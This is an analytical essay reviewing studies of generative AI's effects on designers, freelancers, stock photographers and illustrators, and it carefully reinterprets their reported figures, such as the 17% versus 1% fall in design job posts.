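In the study by Lee and colleagues, disclosing the use of AI cut the click rate by 31.5%, which The Decoder says is relative to unlabelled human ads. On that basis, for every 100 clicks on a human ad, an unlabelled AI-made ad gets up to 119 and a labelled one about 68, so the label alone would reduce the AI ad's clicks by some 40%. The EU's AI Act requires clear marking of AI content, so human-made advertising could regain some ground there if advertisers comply and viewers notice the labels.

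People who think less of AI-made work don't always spend less on it. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued art less when they believed AI had made it or had helped a human artist make it. PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep* reports a meta-analysis by De Rooij, which pooled experiments from 2017 to 2024 and found that an "AI" label even affects how people see colour and brightness. But when Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read a short story, the label lowered their ratings without lowering how much they would pay or work to finish it. A registered experiment on pictures, *Valuing AI Art*, gives each participant £12 to bid in sealed auctions for AI-made or human-made work, which is a much better test than asking for an opinion.

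Viewers also mistake real photographs for AI images. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter differed little between the two. But many people who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-made, and people who thought this about either image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter. The experimenters did not control what people believed about the images, so some of this gap may come from people who already distrusted the outlet. Still, suspicion of AI can apparently count against photographers who haven't used it.

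### From minutes saved to jobs

If every designer at a studio made 50% more ads, the gain that Ju and Aral measured, the studio would need a third fewer designers to fill the same orders. It would need as many designers as before if clients also ordered 50% more ads. The effect on jobs depends on how much of the saving reaches clients and how strongly demand responds to price. The experiment measured neither, because nobody in it bought an ad. The researchers paid participants $9 each, plus a chance at a $100 prize based on the number, quality and online performance of their ads.

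Clients may also order more. A client who knows that a new version takes five minutes may ask for ten, which would leave the designer as busy as before. Or the faster task may be only a small part of the week. A designer who spends a fifth of her week building comment panels and does it 26% faster saves about 5% of her working time.

A trial also limits who does the work. Figma's had the same 50 designers and 50 managers throughout, but in the market, easier work attracts newcomers. If people who could never have built the comment panel begin selling comment panels, the price falls for everyone, including designers whom a trial would count as unaffected by AI because their speed hasn't changed.

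## Evidence from freelance marketplaces

Marketplaces such as Upwork can reveal effects that trials can't, because clients can stop ordering and newcomers can start selling. Displacement should also appear there sooner than in ordinary jobs. A web shop that employs a retoucher saves no wages until it dismisses her, and she probably has other duties that somebody still has to do, whereas a shop that hires freelancers can stop posting jobs. Freelance jobs are also close to single tasks, such as one logo or one batch of cut-outs, so when software can do the task, little of the job remains.

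Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou make much the same case in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* and warn that the results may not carry over to people in traditional employment. Marketplaces also record each stage of a sale, from the job post and bids to the hire and payment. Researchers who counted different stages have reached very different estimates of AI's effect on image work.

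### A 17% fall, or a 1% fall

The largest estimate comes from Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*. They collected about 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large global marketplace, which they don't name. They used software to group the posts by the skills that clients tended to ask for together. The image work was graphic design and 3D modelling. They compared it with data entry, audio services and video services, which they call "manual-intensive" jobs.

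In the year after the first image generators opened to the public in July 2022, posts for image work fell by 17% relative to the comparison group. The fall was 18% for graphic design and 16% for 3D modelling. Up to November 2022, before ChatGPT could affect either group, it was about 13%. The two groups had moved together in the months before July 2022, and three other statistical methods gave falls of between 10% and 16%. (One of them found a fall of only about 3% for 3D modelling, which could be chance.)

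A summary table in the study's February 2024 working paper suggests instead that image posts fell by only about 1% relative to the comparison group. Image work's share of all posts on the marketplace grew by 9.6%, from 27.6% before the generators to 30.2% afterwards. The comparison group's share grew by 10.9%, from 12.2% to 13.5%. Both shares grew because posts for writing and software shrank faster.

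Both figures come from the same posts, but they weight them differently. For the 17%, Demirci and colleagues counted the weekly posts in each of 61 countries, took the logarithm of each count, and gave every country and every kind of work the same weight. The table also lists those average logarithms, so the headline is easy to reproduce. They fell by 0.36 for graphic design and 0.32 for 3D modelling, and by 0.25, 0.07 and 0.14 for data entry, audio and video:

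$$\frac{-0.36-0.32}{2}-\frac{-0.25-0.07-0.14}{3}\approx -0.187, \qquad e^{-0.187}\approx 0.83$$

Audio services supplied only 7% of the comparison group's posts, but they count for a third of this calculation, and they barely fell. Weighting each kind of work by its number of posts changes the 17% to about 13%. The rest of the gap probably arises because small countries count as much as large ones. For example, if a large country has 1,000 design posts a week before and after, while a small one goes from four to two, the total falls by 0.2%. The average of the logarithms (adding one to each count, since zero has no logarithm) falls by 0.26, equivalent to a 23% decline.

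The 17% describes demand from a typical country, and most countries post few jobs. For a designer who can bid on jobs from anywhere, the 1% is more relevant because it describes total demand. The journal version still gives 17%, and people who quote it as the share of design jobs that AI has taken are misreading it.

The 1% is fragile too, because it depends heavily on what image work is compared with.

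| Comparison | Share of posts before | Share of posts after | Implied relative change in image posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 8.45% | 8.82% | up 5% |
| Audio services | 0.87% | 1.06% | down 10% |
| Video services | 2.86% | 3.63% | down 14% |
| All three together | 12.18% | 13.51% | down 1% |

Data entry is an odd choice as the comparison group for work unaffected by AI. Data entry keyers scored higher than any other occupation in Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index of what AI can learn by practice. If ChatGPT replaced some data entry work from late 2022, the comparison understates any decline in demand for image work.

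Video has the opposite problem, since demand for it was growing for other reasons. Bloomberry counted Upwork posts after ChatGPT's release. According to Entrepreneur, posts for graphic design rose in that count, while posts for video editing and production rose by 39%. If design posts had grown by 10%, a comparison with video would have shown a relative fall of 21% ($1.10/1.39 \approx 0.79$).

### Fewer image freelancers with any work

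*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed freelancers instead of posts. Its data are Upwork profiles collected in April 2023, each with the person's full history of jobs on the platform. The part of the study on images uses about 81,000 profiles. The affected group is freelancers, including retouchers, who sell design, image editing and art services. The rest of the sample, which includes video editors and data entry workers, is the comparison group. The study left out writers because ChatGPT would have affected them.

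After the image generators arrived, the affected freelancers' monthly jobs fell by 2.1% and their monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to other freelancers, both statistically significant declines. Hui and colleagues found almost identical declines for writers after ChatGPT's release. Those declines involved different people at a different time, which makes a coincidence less likely.

The true fall in jobs was probably larger than 2.1%. Most freelancers have no work in a given month, and an ordinary logarithm can't handle zeros, so Hui and colleagues used a substitute, the inverse hyperbolic sine:

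$$\operatorname{asinh}(x) = \ln\left(x+\sqrt{x^2+1}\right)$$

A drop of 0.021 on this scale means a fall of about 2.1% only when the numbers are large. Someone who goes from one job to none loses 0.88 on the scale, although she has lost 100% of her work.

A simpler result from the same study shows the size of the effect more clearly. The chance that an image freelancer got any job in a given month fell by 1.4 percentage points. Since 24% of freelancers across the whole sample worked in a typical month, that means about 6% fewer had any work. Those who did had about 2% fewer jobs, which brings the total drop in jobs to about 7%.

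The earnings figure is harder to interpret. A freelancer whose pay goes from $100 a month to nothing falls 5.3 points on the scale, but would fall 9.9 if the researchers had recorded pay in cents. The "5.2%" therefore depends partly on the unit of currency. The result is still good evidence that earnings fell. The average freelancer in the sample made only about $230 a month to begin with.

The estimate is probably too small because the "after" period includes several months when most clients had no image generator to replace a freelancer with. Hui and colleagues count every month after April 2022 as "after", but OpenAI released DALL-E 2 to only a limited number of users that April. Midjourney followed in July, and DALL-E 2 didn't open to everyone until September.

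### Did the best freelancers lose most?

Hui and colleagues found that none of the six signs of quality they tested, including past earnings, client ratings and hourly rate, protected image freelancers. Those with higher past earnings lost more. Their regression implies the following falls, relative to freelancers in unaffected occupations.

| Past earnings on Upwork | Fall in monthly jobs | Fall in monthly income |
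|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $1,000 | 3% | 8% |
| $10,000 | 5.5% | 16% |

(The percentages follow the researchers' reading of the scale, with the reservations above.)

INFORMS's press release, *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), exaggerated the pattern. In the regression, each 2.7-fold increase in a writer's past earnings went with an additional 0.5% drop in job opportunities. In the press release, Hui attributes that 0.5% drop to each 1% increase in past earnings.

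Even the milder version may partly reflect how many jobs each freelancer had to lose. A freelancer who has earned $100 in total rarely works, so she has almost no monthly jobs to lose, while a busy one can lose several. For image work, three of the six signs of a strong record (the number of past jobs, Upwork's "Top Rated" badge and the hourly rate) made no detectable difference. The study gives good reason to doubt that a strong record protects image freelancers, but only weak evidence that it harms them.

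If the pattern is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Weaker freelancers may have adopted AI more eagerly and closed part of the gap with stronger ones, as less skilled people did in the trials of writing and customer support. Or expensive freelancers may have lost work because their prices were too high. Hui and colleagues found that high-quality freelancers did not significantly lower their prices after the generators arrived. They couldn't see who used AI, so they couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

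### How one lost job appears in different records

Demirci and colleagues' 17% fall in posts and Hui and colleagues' 2.1% fall in paid jobs can both be right, because only about a quarter of the posts in Demirci and colleagues' data led to a hire. Suppose 1,000 image posts lead to 250 hires. If clients who were only half-interested now try an image generator instead of posting, there may be 830 posts and 245 hires, a fall of 17% in posts and 2% in paid jobs.

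The two kinds of record also miss different events. Here are five things that might happen to a retoucher who sells cut-outs on a marketplace.

| Event | Count of posts | Records of existing freelancers | Displacement by AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her client uses software and doesn't post | Falls | Fall | Yes |
| A newcomer with AI does the job for half the price | No change | Fall | Yes, as lower pay |
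| The client posts, tries software while waiting, and hires nobody | No change | Fall | Yes |
| She loses all her clients to software and deletes her profile | Falls | No trace | Yes |
| She and her best client move their business off the platform | Falls | Fall | No |

The problem in the fourth row affects every study that starts from a snapshot of profiles. Hui and colleagues saw only people who still had an active profile in April 2023. If those who lost the most work were the most likely to leave, their estimate of the loss is too low. The problem in the last row makes losses look too large, because a freelancer whose regular clients pay her directly appears to have lost them. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research that few freelancers use several platforms at once, but that doesn't show how many take their clients with them when they leave.

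### When buyers choose by price

If clients notice that a beginner's cut-outs are now as clean as a veteran's, they have less reason to pay the veteran more. Theory predicts this commoditization for bulk catalogue work.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from the start of 2021 to March 2026. For every quarter, they trained a model to predict how much work each freelancer got, using four kinds of information from the freelancer's profile: self-description, credentials (education, past employment and portfolio), reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. They then measured how much each kind contributed to the prediction, and whether that changed more after ChatGPT's release in occupations where language models can do more of the work.

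The blocks overlap. Good reviews and high rates, for example, often go together. Siddiq and Zhang therefore measured each block's contribution with Shapley values, which average the contribution over every order in which the blocks could be given to the model. Suppose the model predicts 1.0 for a freelancer without any information about her. Her reputation alone raises the prediction to 1.6, her price alone raises it to 1.2, and both together raise it to 1.7. Reputation adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is 0.55. Price adds 0.2 or 0.1, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.7, the difference between the full prediction and the starting point.

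In the most exposed occupations, the Shapley values of the three blocks other than price fell by a combined 7.8% relative to unexposed occupations, while the value for price rose 1.1%. The 7.8% fall doesn't mean that clients cared 7.8% less about experience. Shapley values have to add up to predicted demand, and demand for these freelancers had fallen by 7.0%, so some of the blocks had to fall by about that much in total, whatever clients thought of experience. Siddiq and Zhang make the same point.

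The rise in price is more informative because it went against the general decline. But the importance of price was already shifting in exposed occupations before ChatGPT, by about a seventh of the later effect, which weakens this evidence.

A high price can also attract clients who take it as a sign of quality, so if price predicts demand better, clients aren't necessarily looking for bargains. Siddiq and Zhang therefore ran two direct tests. The first compared freelancers who had benefited more from their profiles before ChatGPT with those who had benefited less. The second compared freelancers who charged above the median with those who charged below it.

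| Gap in demand, most exposed occupations relative to unexposed ones | Whole period after ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong profiles over weak ones | narrowed by 6.2% | narrowed by 10.3% |
| Expensive freelancers over cheap ones | narrowed by 3.2% (could be chance) | narrowed by 7.9% |

The last column is the best evidence so far that AI is turning freelance work into a commodity. The first row has the same weakness as Hui and colleagues' result on top earners. Freelancers count as strong largely because they were already getting plenty of work, so they had more to lose. The second row mostly avoids this problem because price and profile strength are almost unrelated in the data.

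Siddiq and Zhang analysed only freelancers who had won a contract in 2022, which excluded about three-quarters of the profiles on the site, including everyone who joined later. If a client replaced one of these freelancers with someone who joined in 2024 and charged half as much, the data would include the lost contract but not the move to a cheaper worker. The study may therefore understate the shift towards low prices and overstate the fall in demand.

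Image work is a bigger problem. Siddiq and Zhang use the strictest version of Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, which counts only what a language model can do alone. Legal translation scores 0.80 and photography 0.02, so photographers are almost entirely in the unexposed group. If image generators have made photographers more interchangeable too, the gap between the exposed and unexposed groups shrinks and the estimates are too low. The study is strong evidence of commoditization in translation and other work with words. For image work, it shows only that clients on the same site seem to notice when AI narrows the differences between freelancers.

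Other studies of text work have similar findings. Oxford Internet Institute's *The winners and losers of generative AI in the freelance job market* summarises research on demand for individual skills after ChatGPT. Demand moved away from expert workers for skills that AI can replace, but may move towards greater expertise for skills that AI complements. A retoucher may well sell both a replaceable skill, such as making masks, and a complementary one, such as judging when a picture is "too sweet".

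### Who the newcomers are

In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) had data on every post, bid and payment on a leading platform from September 2021 to August 2023, so they could follow newcomers. In the types of work closest to what ChatGPT does, the number of jobs fell more than the number of freelancers bidding for them, so each remaining job attracted more bids. Demirci and colleagues likewise found more competition for writing and coding jobs, and the remaining jobs were more complex and better paid.

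Liu and colleagues found that the crowding was worst in programming, although demand there had fallen too. ChatGPT could write code from a plain request, so freelancers from other fields started to bid for programming work. Programming jobs also paid more, an average of $345 compared with $239 for other jobs. The freelancers who moved tended to be those with better ratings and more revenue per bid, and they benefited from the move.

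Design has a similar barrier. A copywriter may know what a poster should say but not how to use Photoshop, and an image generator removes much of that obstacle. If she starts to offer the poster along with the text, her good reviews and her client's trust would make her a harder rival for designers than a beginner with the same software. Liu and colleagues' evidence is about code, so the number of people who have moved into design may be different. But it suggests that a count of new accounts would miss much of the competition, because the people moving in are already on the platform.

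### Small jobs and first jobs

The data in the studies that isolate image work stop at 2023, when image models were much worse than they are now. Most of the evidence for later years comes from the platforms' own figures and counts by outside firms, which have no comparison group.

In June 2025 Upwork's own research found that AI was replacing some freelance work but only in a narrow range, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that a year later the company cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million and now assumes "a heightened pace of AI-related automation". Changes to Google's search engine were also sending it fewer new clients. Fewer clients would mean fewer job posts for every kind of work, including work that AI can't do, so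 a raw fall in posts on Upwork in 2026 overstates AI's effect.

Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that managers told investors in early 2026 that the damage was concentrated in contracts of $500 or less. This fits the capability tests. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, and agents did best on the cheaper projects. A cut-out or a simple poster costs well under $500.

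Huxiu also reports that the data firm Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. Posts fell in 11 of 12 categories, by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. The share of projects open to beginners dropped from nearly 15% in 2024 to under 9% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the number of entry-level projects fell by a further 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole.

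Some of this may be a change of label, since clients decide which jobs to call entry-level. A client who once hired a beginner to make a poster may now draft it herself and ask for an experienced designer to fix it. Either way, beginners have fewer chances to get started. This matters more on a marketplace than elsewhere because clients choose freelancers partly by their reviews, and earlier research cited by Siddiq and Zhang found that an early reputation improves later hiring. If clients are also giving less weight to reputation, as Siddiq and Zhang's results suggest, a first review is harder to get and less useful.

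More freelancers may be competing for the remaining jobs. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled American knowledge workers and found that 38% freelanced, up from 28% a year earlier. That is a very large increase for one year, and Upwork has an obvious interest in showing that freelancing is booming. But even a rise of a few points would mean more people bidding for fewer job posts.

Huxiu reports that in one Upwork category, generative AI and creative production, the number of contracts rose 90% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, while average income per contract fell 13%. Total income in the category therefore rose by about 65% ($1.90 \times 0.87 \approx 1.65$). This resembles the hopeful account in which cheaper pictures attract enough new buyers to keep people employed.

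But the amount of work in a contract can change. If AI lets a freelancer finish each one in half the time, 90% more contracts would mean 5% fewer hours. The category also includes both building AI tools and making pictures, and some of the growth may come from clients who used to post the same job under graphic design. Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, traced a similar emergence of AI jobs in more than 1.8 million posts on Freelancer.com, where ChatGPT was the tool clients most often wanted. Some of those jobs are surely new work, but they help a retoucher who has lost her catalogue client only if she can do them.

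Upwork has most of the records that would settle these questions, including the hours worked on hourly contracts, the prices clients paid, and which accounts closed. In November 2026 it published a joint study with OpenAI, *Work at the Frontier*. The main findings are that demand for freelance services is shifting, that clients are combining skills in new ways, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

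Both companies have a stake in that conclusion, since OpenAI sells the software and Upwork earns money when people hire freelancers. The average budget would also rise if software simply removed the small jobs. Suppose a marketplace has 100 design contracts at $100 and 20 at $1,000, for an average of $250. If 80 of the small contracts disappear and nothing else changes, the average rises to $550, but the number of contracts falls by two-thirds and total pay falls from $30,000 to $22,000.

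## Evidence from markets for finished images

A client on Upwork pays for a person's work, whereas a magazine or web shop that goes to a stock library buys a licence for a picture that already exists. Photographers and illustrators upload these pictures without knowing who will want them. Someone with an image generator can fill the same library much faster, and buyers see both kinds of picture in the same search results. Economists call it crowding out if human-made work then leaves the market because AI-made work takes its buyers or attention.

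Three sudden events have let researchers measure AI's effect on markets for finished images: a stock library's decision to admit AI images, the launch of an image generator aimed at one style of art, and hackers' theft of that generator three days later.

### A stock library admits AI images

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an unnamed library of almost half a billion images and videos. The library announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI-made images, and began doing so six months later. Sellers had to label them, and anyone caught lying lost their account. Because of copyright worries, the library banned AI images that show real brands. AI images could therefore compete under the search term "tennis ball" but not under "Starbucks".

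Goldberg and Lam treated each of 1,841 search terms, 395 of them for brands, as a small market and collected 3.3 million images by 62,000 sellers. They compared the change in the open markets with the change in the closed ones. The newer estimates Goldberg presented in May 2026 appear in Kellogg School of Management's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026).

| Change in open markets relative to closed ones | 2025 paper | 2026 abstract |
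|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | +136% |
| New human-made images | −20% | −15% |
| Active sellers | +89% | +47% |
| Sellers of human-made images | −22% | −29% |
| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Human-made images sold | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 paper is better known for reporting a 78% rise in images and a 39% rise in sales. Both figures are changes in logarithms that Goldberg and Lam read as percentages. The coefficient for images is 0.786, which means the number of images grew by a factor of $e^{0.786} \approx 2.19$. That is a rise of 119%, a figure that also appears in one passage of the paper.

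The two versions disagree a good deal about how much the market grew, but both put the loss of human-made sales at around 30%. A check in the 2025 paper shows the same pattern. The data reveal only whether an image has ever sold, so Goldberg and Lam assumed that each sold image had sold in the month it went up. When they spread the sales over later months instead, following the pattern in a smaller sample, the growth in total sales shrank from 48% to 13%, while the fall for human-made images was 34%. (An image that sold once also counts the same as one that sold 500 times, so none of these figures is revenue.)

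The comparison with brand pictures may exaggerate the loss. If sellers upload 100 human-made images a month to each group of markets, then move ten from the open markets to the closed brand markets, the counts become 90 and 110. The estimated fall would be 18%, although the total hasn't changed. Goldberg and Lam tried to rule this out by giving more weight to the brand markets whose pictures least resembled those in the open markets, and got largely similar results.

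The timing is harder to explain, because the decline began before many AI images had arrived. In the six months between the announcement and the opening, the number of people uploading human-made images to open markets fell by 16% and sales of their images fell by 13%. Some sellers may have left in anticipation. But Midjourney and its rivals were already on sale, so some buyers may have stopped licensing images they could make themselves, such as a picture of a tennis ball for a blog. That would also be displacement, though the library's decision to admit AI images wouldn't have caused it.

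### Which photographers left?

In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, Waikar (2025) quotes Goldberg as saying that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave". The evidence is that the remaining human-made images scored slightly higher on a model that predicts from a picture whether it will sell. The model's predictions are rough. Given one image that sold and one that didn't, it ranks them correctly about 72% of the time.

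Another result in the 2025 paper is evidence against his view. The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, so ten equal sellers score 1,000 and four score 2,500. The index rose by about 540 points among sellers of human-made images, in markets where it averaged 1,400. If only people with negligible sales had left, the index would hardly have changed.

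Some of the sellers counted as having left may also still be in the market. A photographer who switched entirely to generating images counts as one fewer human seller and one more AI seller, and she may be earning more than before.

The 2025 version's figures imply that each remaining human seller sold about 12% fewer images on average (sales divided by sellers). The 2026 version's figures imply that each sold about as many as before but had to upload about 20% more images to sell them ($0.85/0.71 \approx 1.20$).

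### What a fixed price hides

Buyers at this library pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and every image costs the same however the seller made it. The seller gets 33% of the price, or about a dollar per licence on a $30 plan with ten images. Photographers can't cut their prices to compete with AI images, and sellers who generate pictures in seconds can't pass the saving on to buyers. Buyers who came to the library after it admitted AI images came for the wider choice. The study therefore provides no evidence about the price of images, and the rise in sales it found can't be used to estimate the elasticity of demand.

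When prices are fixed, competition affects the chance that an image sells. Before the change, 24% of new images in the open markets sold. For human-made images, that share then fell by 5.6 percentage points relative to the brand markets, so a photographer who uploads 100 pictures can expect to sell about 18 instead of 24. If each of those pictures is licensed once for $1, she earns about $18 instead of $24.

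### Rare subjects and popular ones

Goldberg and Lam also split their markets at the median size, 374 images, and found that AI images multiplied most in the small ones.

| Change relative to closed markets | Small markets | Large markets |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +163% | +85% |
| New human-made images | −13% | −25% |
| All images sold | +63% | +35% |
| Human-made images sold | −23% | −38% |

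The probable reason is cost. A photograph of "road rage" requires a car, a road and a couple of people to act angry, but few buyers search for the subject and a licence sells for a dollar. Many rare subjects had few images because photographing them wasn't profitable. An image generator removes most of the cost, so sellers filled these gaps first.

Goldberg and Lam write that production in niche markets tipped almost completely to AI, which goes further than their estimates do. Human-made images did end up with a smaller share there than in large markets, but mainly because so many AI images arrived. Photographers of popular subjects lost more of their sales. (Niche photographers kept uploading, so their odds of selling any one new picture got worse.)

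Uploads of human-made pictures fell less in markets for pictures of people, by 17% compared with 23% elsewhere. The library requires a signed release from anyone recognisable, which is awkward to provide for a face made up by software, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that this legal rule helps human work to survive. The rule doesn't seem to have protected income, since sales of human-made pictures fell by 32% in markets for pictures of people and by 31% in the rest.

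Their data end around the start of 2024, and sellers have kept uploading AI images in large numbers since then. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports 342 million human-made images in the library and, by its own calculation, about 313 million AI-generated ones. Sellers had uploaded the AI images over three years and the human-made ones over twenty. Adobe had reportedly begun to limit uploads.

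### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pictures are free to view on Pixiv, the largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Illustrators post there to gain a following, and some earn money from it through paid subscriptions, private commissions and printed books. In October 2022 the company Anlatan added an image generator to its NovelAI service, which started at $10 a month. The generator was unusually good at this style.

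Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, analysed 10.5 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023 by people who were on Pixiv before the NovelAI image generator launched. They compared illustrators with comic artists. NovelAI couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next, so by November 2022 AI pictures made up 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics.

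| Established illustrators | Change in monthly posts, relative to comic artists |
|---|---|
| All | −10% |
| Those who mostly link to paid work | −14% |
| Most prolific 1% | about −15% |
| Rest of the more prolific half | −7% to −10% |
| Less prolific half | +7% |

The average illustrator posted 1.56 pictures a month, so a 10% fall is about one fewer picture every six months. The rise among the least prolific illustrators fits the idea that a generator helps beginners with sketches and details, but Kim and colleagues call that explanation speculative.

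The 14% fall in commercial illustrators' posting looks worse than it is because it is measured against comic artists who sell their work, and they posted about 12% more after the launch than other comic artists did. Relative to those other comic artists, commercial illustrators' posting fell by only about 4% ($0.857 \times 1.12 \approx 0.96$), so they may have done badly only compared with a group that was doing well.

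Viewers' attention changed more than illustrators' output. Pixiv viewers can bookmark pictures to save them, and each bookmark has a date. After the launch, illustrations by established creators collected between 28.5% and 32.4% fewer new bookmarks per post than comics did. However, bookmark counts for the two groups had already begun to diverge in the two months before the launch, which Kim and colleagues attribute to an unusually large comics fair in August 2022. Some of the loss may therefore have other causes.

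Better evidence that AI pictures compete for viewers comes from fan art. Most posts on Pixiv feature characters from an existing franchise, such as Pokémon, and AI users favoured some franchises over others. Kim and colleagues compared each franchise's monthly AI posts after the launch with its monthly illustration posts before it. Where there was one AI post for every two earlier illustrations, their estimates imply about 45% fewer bookmarks per post than in a franchise with no AI posts. Illustrators there also posted about 7% less, but that link could be due to chance.

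The 15% of Pixiv illustrators whose usual subjects had attracted the most AI pictures adapted by cutting back on the search tags that AI users favour and drawing characters from more franchises. Fewer than 0.5% of established creators mostly posted AI pictures after the launch, although Pixiv's label would not identify someone who used a generator only for a first sketch. Newcomers produced nearly nine-tenths of the AI pictures, and those who joined to post AI illustrations uploaded about 15 a month each.

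### The price of a character drawing

On 6 October 2022, three days after the NovelAI launch, hackers stole the model and put it online, where anyone could download it and run it for free. Because the Pixiv figures are monthly, they combine the effects of the launch and the leak. Chinese artists and their clients had little access to foreign image generators before the leak, but the stolen model spread quickly on Chinese social media.

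*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) uses the leak to study Mihuashi, China's leading site for commissioning art. A client posts a description and a price range, interested artists reply, and the client picks one. The data cover 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023. The paper treats full-body drawings of anime characters, the kind of image the leaked model makes, as the affected market and wallpapers as the comparison.

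Zhang and colleagues report that prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%. These figures are again changes in logarithms, and they are consistent once converted to percentages. If they were already percentages, revenue would have fallen by a fifth ($2.21 \times 0.36 \approx 0.80$).

| Character drawings, relative to wallpapers | Average price | Orders | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
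| All orders | −47% | +235% | +76% |
| Personal orders | −63% | 19 times as many | 7 times as much |
| Commercial orders | −9% | +48% | +34% |
| Completed orders | −39% | +223% | +97% |

Most of the growth came from people who wanted a cheap drawing for their own use. The nineteenfold rise started from a small base and amounted to about 130 extra orders a week. Zhang and colleagues describe commercial orders as relatively stable, but they estimate that these grew by nearly half while the price stayed almost the same.

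This is the only one of the three studies that measures both prices and quantities, and it implies an elasticity of about 1.9 ($1.21/0.643$), well above the 1 at which paid work begins to grow in the retouching example. But the average price can fall without anyone charging less. If ten clients a week each pay 1,000 yuan, and thirty newcomers then join them who want something simpler for 300, the average drops by 53%, orders quadruple, and the same formula gives an elasticity of 1.9. Zhang and colleagues also took each price from the bottom of the client's posted range, which may not be what the client paid.

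The statistical support is also thin. The printed margins of error are around a quadrillionth, which the usual formula can give when comparing only two categories. If wallpapers did badly over the winter for an unrelated reason, the estimates would count the difference as an effect of AI.

Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the completed orders that followed it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these artists should embrace generative AI, but their data don't show who used it or how many hours artists worked. The data also end less than five months after the leak, when a newcomer would barely have had time to build a portfolio. Completed orders more than tripled while their total value doubled, so artists' hourly pay fell unless the average drawing took them at least 39% less time. That is quite possible if they used a generator or made simpler drawings.

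### Artists who took up generators

In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee analysed over 4 million works by more than 50,000 artists on a large art-sharing site, about 5,800 of whom were known to have chosen to use AI image generators. These adopters' monthly output jumped at first, then settled at about 25% above what it would otherwise have been. By the sixth month after adoption, about 3% of views of their work led to the viewer marking it as a favourite, up from 2% before.

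An artist who is newly enthusiastic may both post more and try a new tool, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. Zhou and Lee tested for this in several ways and concluded that it didn't explain their results.

On average, adopters' pictures became more alike in subject and style, although the most unusual subjects became more unusual. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, found that adopters produced more highly original pictures mainly because they produced more pictures. If an artist goes from posting 20 works, two of them original, to posting 40, three of them original, they contribute more new ideas, but buyers have to look through more ordinary work to find them. Viewers can favourite a picture for free, so neither study shows that adopters earned more.

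### Why the winners differed

Established creators who worked without AI lost buyers or attention on the stock library and Pixiv, while established artists as a group earned more on Mihuashi. Much of this difference comes from whom the researchers counted. A photographer who starts generating images and doubles her sales counts as a loss to human-made work in the stock study, while an illustrator who does the same on Mihuashi counts as an established artist who gained. None of the three studies shows how the same people's earnings differed with and without AI.

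Prices probably matter too. On Mihuashi, clients could offer less, and many new ones did, so artists got many small orders. A subscriber to a stock library pays the same for every picture, so cheaper production could only lead to more pictures competing for each licence. The evidence from books on Amazon is similar. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that novels without AI text lost the most ground in genres where AI had spread furthest, especially where many titles were on Kindle Unlimited, a flat-fee subscription. Between 2023 and 2026, the number of self-published books with sales in their sample grew 19.2-fold but revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per title fell by more than half.

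Someone who wants a picture of a tennis ball can use any good one, but someone commissioning a picture of her own character needs an artist who will listen and make changes. Zhang and colleagues think this is why clients still went to established artists. But job posts for graphic design fell on the marketplace that Demirci and colleagues studied, so direct contact with clients is not enough to protect designers.

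Artists often ask for labels on AI work as a remedy. The stock library and Pixiv both had them, and human-made work lost ground on both. It might have lost more without labels, but neither study includes an unlabelled market for comparison. In May 2023 Pixiv limited mass uploads and changed how viewers can filter out AI pictures. Those changes would make a good test, but Kim and colleagues ended their analysis in March to avoid them.

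### Uploads and income

Artists can post less without making or earning less. In November 2022 the art site DeviantArt launched its own image generator and, by default, put every member's work into the training data. It reversed the default after two days, but by then many artists had closed their accounts or stopped posting. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, followed artists whose work the site had featured and who didn't use AI. Digital artists posted 21% fewer works afterwards, relative to people who make things such as jewellery and dolls by hand. Among those who also had Instagram accounts, digital artists posted as much there as before, so they were apparently still making art but no longer wanted to put it on DeviantArt.

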